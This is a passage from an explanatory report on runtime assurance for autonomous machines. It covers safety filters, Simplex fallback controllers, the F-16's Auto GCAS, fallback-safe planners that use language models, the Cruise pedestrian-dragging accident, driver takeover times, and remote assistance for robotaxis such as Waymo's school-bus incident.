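| Worst case for uncontrolled motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

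The large errors were three times the size of the small ones. The filter in the fourth row was safe but slow to compute, and 2 to 3 per cent of its flights ran out of time. The filter has to find a single action that works in every state the aircraft might be in. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, no steering direction works for both, and the aircraft hesitates.

Rober and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent. They also added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none with the learned margin. But the learned margin comes from a neural network and has no formal guarantee outside its training conditions, so the filter needs its own operating envelope. A network that only sets a margin is probably easier to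 test than one that controls the whole machine.

**The actuators.** The wall example assumed that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. At position 0 the filter permits 5 metres per second. The robot needs 12.5 metres to stop from that speed but has only 10, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second. The function h = 10 − x is therefore not a valid CBF for this robot, and engineers need one that includes the robot's speed, as B does for the car.

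Even a valid function can fail if the brakes weaken or the road changes, because there may then be no action that satisfies the condition. According to *FAITH* (2026), the optimisation does not define a least harmful action in that case, so engineers have to add one, such as full braking. According to *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026), a lag in the filter's corrections can also affect the stability of the controlled system, a property that most research on robust filters does not measure.

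Because none of the three conditions ever holds perfectly, a controller that needs fewer interventions still makes the machine safer. Suppose a filter fails in 1 of every 1,000 interventions. The machine then has a failure about every 1,000 hours if the controller needs correcting once an hour, and about every million hours if it needs correcting once every 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the controller, not replace it.

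### Certifying the whole set of actions

Some filters calculate no limit on the action. They test each proposal statistically, for instance with a network that estimates its risk. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show why the error rate of such a test can mislead. Many learned planners submit several proposals and carry out the first one the test accepts. Suppose the test accepts a dangerous action with probability α. If all k proposals are dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

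1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α at 5 per cent, this probability is 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. Retrying is enough to cause this, even if the planner is not malicious. The probability stays at 5 per cent if the errors always coincide, but it could reach 100 per cent with only 20 proposals if nothing is known about how the errors are related.

The remedy is to work out the set of permitted actions independently of the proposals, and to limit the probability that the set contains any dangerous action. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest probability of carrying out a dangerous proposal over all possible planners, including one that has access to the true state and picks the worst permitted action. A CBF filter already works this way when its model and state estimate are correct. For example, the robot at position 4 may drive at up to 3 metres per second,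 however many speeds its planner proposes.

The proof also requires that the planner cannot bypass the filter, whether through a direct connection to the motors or indirectly. For example, if the filter skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, an overconfident planner can send any action to the motors.

The error probabilities of successive sets add up over a trip. If each set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a dangerous action and the filter runs ten times a second, the chance that at least one set in an hour contains a dangerous action can be as high as 3.6 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend combining a range of possible states that contains the true state throughout the trip with high probability and a deterministic check that permits only actions that are safe in every state in that range. The range has to cover all variables jointly, because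 thirteen separate 95 per cent intervals with independent errors would all be right only 51 per cent of the time.

### States that look alike

A second theorem in the same paper concerns two states that require different decisions but produce similar observations. Suppose the braking car is 60 metres from a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. On a clean dry road it can safely carry on for a moment. On a road with a film of diesel it cannot. Let α be the probability that the filter permits carrying on when the road has diesel on it, β the probability that it refuses when the road is clean, and δ the total variation distance between the observations on the two roads. Then

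α + β + δ ≥ 1.

This applies the earlier limit on OOD detectors to the decision to permit an action. If the two roads produce the same observations, δ is zero. A filter that wrongly permits the action on at most 1 per cent of diesel-covered roads must then refuse it on at least 99 per cent of clean ones. Any filter that permits the action more often on clean roads will also permit it more often on diesel-covered ones.

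The car may still be able to drive safely. Developers could rule out diesel in advance, for instance by keeping the car on a road that staff inspect. The filter could also permit only actions that are safe on both surfaces, such as a lower speed at a longer distance. If no such action exists, the system has to hand over to its fallback.

### The cost of caution

Each of these margins makes the filter reject some actions that would have been safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that work on a learned, compressed version of camera images. Without a filter, a simulated planner reached most of its goals but often made contact with obstacles. Two kinds of filter rejected so many safe actions that the planner stopped before reaching most of its goals.

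A filter can also bring a machine to a halt even without a safety margin. Suppose a robot heads for a goal directly behind a pillar, and its controller always proposes driving straight ahead. As the robot nears the pillar, the safe action closest to the proposed one is to drive ahead more slowly, and eventually to stop. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) calls such stopping points undesired equilibria. A small nudge frees the robot from some of them, but at others it drifts back and stays stuck. Robots among people can also freeze if the filter assumes that every pedestrian might do the worst possible thing, because there may then be no safe way forward.

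Much of this caution arguably comes from poor information or design, which developers can improve. In the camera experiment, a third filter used a separate network trained to represent what matters for safety. It prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it had without a filter. However, contacts with walls became more common, and the experiment used only one simulated environment. *LBA-CBF* (2026) reduces caution by comparing recent motion with a set of possible models. For a car, these might describe dry, wet and icy roads. The filter guards only against the models that still fit the motion, within a tolerance that developers choose. It is probably less effective during gentle driving, which looks much the same on all three surfaces.

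Developers can also measure unnecessary interventions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that tries N random continuations of a proposed action and intervenes if it finds none that is safe. If

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1),

then, whenever the filter intervenes, it can claim with confidence 1 − β that at most a share ε of such continuations was safe. For an ε of 1 per cent and a β of 0.1 per cent, it needs 1,582 samples. The guarantee depends on how the filter draws the samples. A narrow gap between two lorries may be a perfectly good escape route that random sampling hardly ever finds.

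A safety filter need not reduce a controller's performance if it blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable and no others. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a controller learns with such a filter in place and converges to the best behaviour the filter allows, the filtered controller performs as well as the best controller that never breaks a safety requirement.

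Tests of the idea used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. A predictive filter allowed no violations during training. A filter that relied on a learned value function allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two common unfiltered methods. Final performance with either filter matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

The theorem answers only part of the objection, because it assumes a perfect filter, which nobody can compute for most real machines. The experiments suggest that an imperfect filter can be good enough, but they used a simulated car that could always stop safely, which an aircraft cannot do. The theorem also does not cover a controller trained without the filter. Such a controller may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, making the machine jerk back and forth as control switches between them. *Turning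 Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore trains each controller with the filter it will use in operation, so that it learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

Training this way makes the controller dependent on its filter. If the filter always corrected dangerous actions without a penalty, the controller will have learned little about avoiding them, so developers cannot safely remove the filter later. They can replace it with another valid filter, but they then have to retest the controller's performance.

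## Falling back to a simpler controller or a safe stop

A safety filter corrects individual actions, so it works best when most of the controller's proposals are sensible. If rain blocks the camera's view, corrections are no longer enough, and the supervisor has to switch the machine from the learned controller to a fallback controller.

### The Simplex architecture

Most systems that switch controllers in this way use the *Simplex architecture*. Hobbs and colleagues describe its four components. The *advanced controller*, here the learned one, proposes an action in every control cycle. A verified *baseline controller* calculates a safe action in parallel. A monitor checks for an approaching safety violation, and a switch sends one of the two actions to the plant. An ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft is based on this design, and the supervisory layer that Zheng and colleagues propose also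 uses it.

In each cycle, the supervisor applies a switching rule:

1. It predicts the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u), under the advanced controller's action u.
2. It checks whether the baseline controller could keep the machine safe from x⁺ onwards.
3. If so, it carries out u. Otherwise it carries out the baseline's action.

This is the same check as in the simplest predictive filter, and it keeps the machine recoverable for the same reason, provided the model is accurate. Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or have the supervisor simulate the baseline's manoeuvre in every cycle. Simulation adapts more easily to new surroundings, but its errors tend to grow as the manoeuvre gets longer.

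Simulation also allows the use of an unverified baseline. The supervisor stores the last escape manoeuvre that passed the check. If the baseline fails to produce a new one that passes, the machine follows the stored manoeuvre to its end. Even a neural network could then propose the escape manoeuvres. Engineers would need to verify only the simulator, the check and the machine's ability to remain safely in the final state.

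The baseline has to be safe, but it doesn't have to finish the trip or drive well. If a simple controller could do the whole job well enough, Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding runtime assurance, because the extra components cost money, need certification and can themselves fail.

### Switching back

The supervisor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the switching rule permits. A *latched* system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a person's approval.

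Suppose the braking car approaches a stationary vehicle on a dry road, and its learned controller never brakes. The supervisor assumes a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, but the car achieves 7, so each 0.1-second cycle of full braking adds a little margin. After about six cycles, the margin is large enough to let the learned controller act for one. It doesn't brake, the margin disappears, and the baseline takes over again. The car stops in time, with an average deceleration of about 6, but the brakes release several times before it does. A latched system would keep braking until the car had stopped.

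The release condition should also depend on the cause of the alarm. If the car was merely too close to another vehicle, the problem is over once the gap is large enough. If the camera has failed, the supervisor should wait for evidence that it is working again, however large the gap.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, is a Simplex system with a human pilot as the advanced controller. On the F-16, its baseline controller has a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. The monitor predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the present state. If that path comes within a safety buffer above the terrain on a digital map, the system takes over. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot, who can interrupt it at any time.

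The fallback must not rely on the component it replaces. For example, the student pilot rescued in May 2016 had passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, so he could not respond to his instructor's radio calls or the cockpit's spoken warnings. The automatic recovery could still work because it did not require him to be conscious.

According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16V without Auto GCAS, and the jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's repeated calls woke him.

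In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, an executive of the manufacturer credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is strong evidence that a simple fallback can work in service, although the figure comes from the system's seller and excludes crashes the system failed to prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

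Auto GCAS stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off avoids that danger but leaves the pilot without its protection.

Another Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a training flight in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). This jet also lacked Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system could not have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer.

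### What a fallback must satisfy

A fallback has to be reachable from the current state, independent of the component that failed, and safe in the conditions that triggered it. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road, with worn tyres, when heavy rain blinds its camera. The last clear image showed 100 metres of empty road, and the car needs 77 metres to stop. The table assumes that the car can also steer.

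| Fallback | Reachable? | Independent of the camera? | Safe in heavy rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in a lay-by 50 metres ahead, using a map and precise satellite positioning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drive to a lay-by 400 metres ahead, using the camera | Yes | No | Yes, if the car gets there |
| Brake fully in the lane | Yes | Yes | Only if drivers behind see the car in time |

None of these is fully satisfactory, and the camera's failure is only part of the reason. At 15 metres per second the car would have needed 45 metres to stop, so it could have used the nearer lay-by. A machine may therefore need to change how it drives before anything goes wrong, so that a fallback is available when the alarm sounds.

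### Keeping an escape open

The fallback-safe planner of Sinha and colleagues does this automatically. It distinguishes the learned perception system's state estimate, which may be wrong by any amount after a fault, from a few simpler measurements that remain accurate. When a taxiing aircraft's camera fails, for example, encoders still measure its speed, which is enough information to brake to a stop but not to follow the centreline.

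The planner needs a *recovery set*, a set of safe states that the machine can remain within using only the simpler measurements, as long as disturbances stay within an assumed limit. A stopped aircraft is in such a set because it only has to stay where it is.

In every cycle, the planner calculates a normal plan that pursues the task and a fallback plan that relies only on the simpler measurements. Let R_k be the set of all states the machine could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, given the assumed disturbances and the largest perception error the designers tolerate. With X as the safe set, X_R as the recovery set and T as the planning horizon, the plans must satisfy three constraints:

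- R_k ⊆ X for every k from 0 to T, so the escape is safe throughout.
- R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R, so it ends in the recovery set.
- Both plans begin with the same action.

Because of the shared first action, the machine is always carrying out the first step of an escape, even in normal operation. If the alarm sounds in the next cycle, the machine continues with the second step of the escape plan it already has, without needing a new position estimate, which might be wrong. If the machine is heading somewhere from which no escape exists, the planner has to slow it down or change its course before it gets there.

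The planner thus keeps the fallback reachable and independent of the learned perception, as long as the alarm sounds no later than the first excessive perception error. Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration to limit the probability of a late alarm. If N calibration runs contain a fault and operating conditions follow the same distribution, the probability that the machine stays safe throughout a run is at least

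1 − δ − 1/(N + 1),

where δ is the risk level chosen for the monitor. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore requires at least 19 runs with a fault.

The designers also have to choose the largest tolerable perception error. Raising this limit makes fallbacks less frequent, but the planner must then drive more cautiously all the time to allow for larger errors.

### Taxiing and quadrotor simulations

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on the simulated taxiing aircraft that had left the runway in every rainy run without a monitor. They had trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the designers tolerated perception errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

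They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and tested the system on 900 more. With the permitted risk set at 10 per cent, they observed no runway departures. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have failed. Calibration needed far less data than training the network did, but someone still had to produce the faults.

Two simpler simulations show how the planner changes normal operation. In both, a quadrotor uses vision to estimate its position to within a 10-centimetre box. When vision fails, the estimate becomes a random value between −10 and 10.

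In one simulation, the drone's vision fails after 1.5 seconds, while it is landing. The fallback-safe planner aborts the landing and flies up into open space, while a planner that assumes reliable vision crashes. In the other simulation, the drone has to cross a road on which it must not land. The fallback-safe planner first keeps a landing area on the near side within reach, then slows down and crosses once it has found an escape to the far side. A planner that looks for an escape only after the fault has to crash-land on the road.

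These two simulations illustrate the method but don't measure how reliable it is. Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect monitor, and the landing example treats flying upwards as permanently safe, although a real battery would run out.

Even with the planner, the fallback is not automatically safe in the conditions that triggered it. For example, rain can both block the camera's view and make the runway slippery, and the stop is then safe only if the assumed limit on disturbances includes the loss of grip. The system also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief shower could end the trip.

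### Letting a language model choose

A drone might have several places to land and no rule for choosing between them. A previously unseen object on the ground may be harmless, in which case the best response is to carry on. A large language model can evaluate such cases, but it may take seconds to respond.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that allows for the time a large model takes to answer. A small, fast model compares a description of the present scene with descriptions of normal ones. If the scene is unusual, a larger model chooses between carrying on and several fallbacks that engineers have defined. While the larger model works, the planner keeps all the fallbacks that were available when the alarm was raised within reach, by giving their plans the same actions until the latest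 time an answer is due. A drone using AESOP usually slows down, which gives the model time to answer.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the model had up to 1.5 seconds to choose between two alternative landing areas for a delivery drone. The table shows how often the drone reached the chosen area.

| Planner | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
| Fallback-safe planner that ignores the model's delay | 23% |
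| Planner that looks for an escape only after the alarm | 15% |

These figures do not measure whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose correctly between continuing and falling back in 90 per cent of unusual cases. It missed 11 per cent of those that required a fallback. On the drone hardware, the same method took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer, whereas the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the braking car would travel 378 metres during the 18.9-second wait. Newer models would probably choose better, but the planner would still need a reliable upper limit on their response time and a default action if the answer is late.

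AESOP also worked in demonstrations on a real quadrotor. When another drone occupied its landing site, the quadrotor went to an alternative site, and when both sites were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. A keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the language model correctly decided that the quadrotor could land as planned.

AESOP's fallbacks come from a fixed list. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which instead looks for fallback locations during normal operation. Engineers supply a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and a vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image. Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby. When an alarm goes off, a planner searches for a path that avoids these dangers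 and leads to one of the stored places.

On the drone's computer, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. FORTRESS does this work in advance, so only the safety check (0.01 seconds) and the path search (1.3 seconds) remain after an alarm. That may be fast enough for a drone that can hover, but the braking car would travel another 26 metres in that time.

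To recognise dangers quickly, FORTRESS uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. Developers calibrate how close a description may come to each danger before the system treats the place as unsafe. With a good embedding model, FORTRESS can tell a ladder from a person on a ladder. Ganai and colleagues tested the check with a four-legged robot in a room under construction:

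| Method | Unsafe scenes recognised | Safe scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 100% | 70% |

The best version of FORTRESS interfered least but missed almost one unsafe scene in five. OpenAI's embeddings did worst here but best on written descriptions of road scenes, so developers could not rely on results from one environment to choose an embedding model for another.

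FORTRESS found safe plans more often than earlier methods in a simulated city. However, it doesn't restrict normal flight to keep an escape available, so there may be no escape when an alarm comes. It also surrounds each danger with a zone of fixed size and does not yet handle moving obstacles, wind or changes in grip. It seems promising to combine approaches, with a model suggesting fallback locations in advance and a planner like AESOP's keeping the verified ones within reach.

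### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

In road vehicles, a fallback usually ends in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means as low as the circumstances allow, so the remaining risk may still be considerable.

Suppose the braking car stops in its lane just beyond the crest of a hill. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. If the crest hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 73 kilometres per hour. Stopping on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel could be worse. If many vehicles stop at once, they can also block a city's streets, as robotaxis did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

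A vehicle can reduce some of these risks by pulling over, but that is harder than stopping in the lane. The vehicle has to locate itself, find a free space and check that nobody is in the way. Just after a fault or collision, its perception may be wrong about any of these.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then began to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

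Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to the summary in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that car hit her. When the taxi then hit her too, it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

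Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that Exponent found behind this decision. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her and was wrong about the taxi's position. The investigation also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

The taxi had already stopped after colliding with a pedestrian, and it did further harm by pulling over. Pulling over is normally safer than staying put, but here it was unsafe because the pedestrian might have been under the vehicle. The taxi was able to pull over, but the decision to do so depended on perception that had just failed.

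Pulling over after a minor side collision can make sense, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting for someone to check costs €500 on average, including the risk of a second collision, and that driving over a person causes harm worth €5 million. Waiting is then better if the probability that someone is under the car exceeds 1 in 10,000. That probability is surely higher when the system registers an impact just after tracking a pedestrian close by. A latch that kept the taxi stationary after any such impact would probably have prevented the dragging, even though the system misclassified the collision.

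In meetings with regulators after the collision, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that included the pull-over. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that problems transmitting the video made that part hard or impossible for regulators to see, and that the staff did not mention it aloud. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to Cruise's summary of the order, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

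Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and the firm found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent also worked for Cruise, but its main technical findings are more credible because they are unfavourable to the company.

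### Machines that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its recovery set cannot be a stationary state until it has landed. Hobbs and colleagues describe periodic paths as an alternative, such as a *loiter circle* in which the aircraft keeps turning at a constant height. The radius of a level turn is

r = v²/(g·tan φ),

where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. At 60 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, r is about 640 metres. A fallback-safe planner would therefore have to keep an empty circle of airspace, nearly 1.3 kilometres across, within reach at all times.

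A spacecraft near another one can fall back to coasting around it on an ellipse, which doesn't require its engines. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the coasting spacecraft has to stay at least 500 metres away, and each lap takes about 102 minutes. A small disturbance can push the spacecraft off its path, so engineers need a margin around the path or a controller that corrects the drift.

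Some fallbacks are only temporary. A loiter circle is safe only until the aircraft's fuel runs low, and Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues call such a fallback a recovery controller and distinguish it from a *reversionary controller*, which takes over the remaining task with lower performance. An air taxi without a pilot needs a reversionary controller that can land it, which is much harder to verify than Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up. If the alarm came from the network that checks the landing pad for people, the baseline controller also needs another way to find a clear place to land.

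Recovery manoeuvres for different dangers can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. One experimental design gives each danger its own monitor and recovery manoeuvre, and handles the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify these parts separately, but the climb away from the ground may take the aircraft through the geofence. A system that handles both dangers together can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

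## Handing the decision to a human

A fallback can bring a machine to a safe state but often cannot determine how the trip should continue. A car that has stopped in front of a fallen power line still has to find a way round it or turn back. Developers commonly leave such decisions to a person, who can have one of three roles. In a *takeover*, someone on board resumes driving. In *remote driving*, someone elsewhere steers and brakes over a data link. In *remote assistance*, someone elsewhere gives information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

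The California DMV's 2026 rules define two remote roles. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking, acceleration and gear changes. A remote assistant provides information or advice so that a trip can continue when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also give the vehicle new goals, or alert it that it must fall back to a minimal risk condition. The wider term *remote operations support* also covers customer support and dispatching.

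The three roles differ most in how quickly the person has to act. A driver, whether on board or at a remote desk, has to respond to events on the road as they happen. An assistant can take several seconds or longer if the vehicle can wait safely.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, calls the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving *takeover time*. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured a similar interval for 30 people in a driving simulator and found a mean of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. Visibility, the time gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's acceleration made no significant difference to the interval.

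Suppose the braking car is moving at 20 metres per second when its camera detects a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead, and it signals the driver to take over instead of braking. On a dry road, where the car can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared, the driver has to begin braking within 3.3 seconds to stop a metre short of the vehicle. If reaction times follow a normal distribution with the measured mean and spread, about 4 drivers in 10 would brake too late. On a wet road with worn tyres, the limit is 1.6 seconds, and more than 99 in 100 would brake too late.

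A driver who has taken over may still drive badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls the phase in which the driver resolves the critical situation and readjusts to manual driving *stabilisation*. It cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake pedal but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites two other studies that found stabilisation almost impossible in some cases and recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver to take over.

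The success of a takeover also depends on the driver. *Highly automated driving* reports that working memory was the most important predictor of success, followed by visuomanual coordination and driving experience. People with greater inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse, were more likely to collide. A carmaker cannot select its customers for these abilities, so it has to allow for drivers who do much worse than average.

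International rules give drivers more time than the simulator average. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. In the regulation, a takeover request is called a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car must start a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure. When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. On-board displays that the driver is using for other activities must also switch off as soon as the demand begins.

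At 25 metres per second, the braking car would travel 250 metres in those 10 seconds and another 78 metres while slowing to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The system therefore needs notice of the event roughly 330 metres ahead. A map can provide that notice for a motorway exit, but the camera's range is far too short.

### Rare practice and hard moments

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected that automating the routine work in industrial plants leaves operators with the hardest moments and removes the practice that prepared them for those moments. This objection gets stronger as automation improves. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year and has to take over once every 1,000 kilometres gets practice 15 times a year. If the car improves and the driver has to take over a hundred times less often, that happens about once in seven years, and probably in a situation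 too difficult even for the improved car.

One option is to train people for rare events, as airlines do in simulators. This works for employees, but few private drivers would attend a refresher course every six months. Another option is to give people more time, or to let the machine stop without their help. Neither requires a quick reaction, but stopping can be dangerous too, and someone still has to decide what happens next.

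Remote assistance is a third response. If a few dozen people answer requests from a whole fleet, a situation that each car meets once a year becomes routine for them, which deals well with the lack of practice. However, the assistants have little context because they have not been watching the road before a request arrives, and the whole fleet depends on this small group and its data links.

### Driving over a data link

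A remote driver sees each event late, and the driver's command also takes time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 25 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time, and the remote driver's reaction time adds to the delay.

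Most of the companies therefore do not let remote staff drive. Tesla, however, told Markey in March 2026 that an operator may take direct control as a last resort, only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. The purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to fetch it.

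Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It seems close to the boundary between California's two definitions because the agent determines part of the car's motion.

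### How remote assistance works

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, May Mobility, Waymo and Zoox all describe remote assistance similarly. The vehicle sends a request with sensor data, and a person answers a question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path. The vehicle's software then decides whether and how to act on the response. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Markey, its agents wait in a common pool rather than watching particular cars, and the system assigns each request to someone with the right certification. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way round an obstacle.

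Two delays matter here. The first, *latency*, is the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. Waymo gave a median of about 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Across the companies that answered Markey's office, typical values ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. These differences hardly matter for advice to a waiting car. The second delay is the total time until the answer arrives, including the wait for a free agent and the time that person needs to understand the scene. Waymo said that the car resolves most requests by itself before anyone answers. It put the average total delay at "a matter of seconds", but the delay could be much longer in the worst hour of the year.

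Waymo (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents doing this work worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, but a team in the United States handles the most complex cases, such as collisions. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission on 13 February 2026, Tesla (2026) reported that it had remote operators in Austin and a backup group in the San Francisco Bay Area. The filing doesn't include the number of operators or any figure for delays.

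None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often its vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot judge whether staffing is adequate. If each request took one minute, Waymo's 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour. The fleet made about 2,400 paid trips an hour on average, so the agents could handle nearly two requests per trip if requests arrived evenly. That may be far more than the cars normally need but much less than they need when something goes wrong across a whole city.

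### The school bus in Austin

A quick answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

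A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop at a school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December because of similar incidents. The investigation continues.

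Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes both less likely, because Waymo's overseas staff are the ones with foreign licences and longer delays. The report's more important question is why the car followed unsafe advice when every company had given assurances that its vehicles would reject it. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its own perception was uncertain.

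It could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software gives a 90 per cent probability that the bus is loading, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent.

That probability is too high to drive past children. A second "No" from an agent who had not seen the first answer would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent if the two agents' errors were independent, but they might not be, for instance if both agents saw the same blurred image. The car could also wait until the bus left, which would delay it by perhaps a minute.

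### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, they first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited at the junction for the answer.

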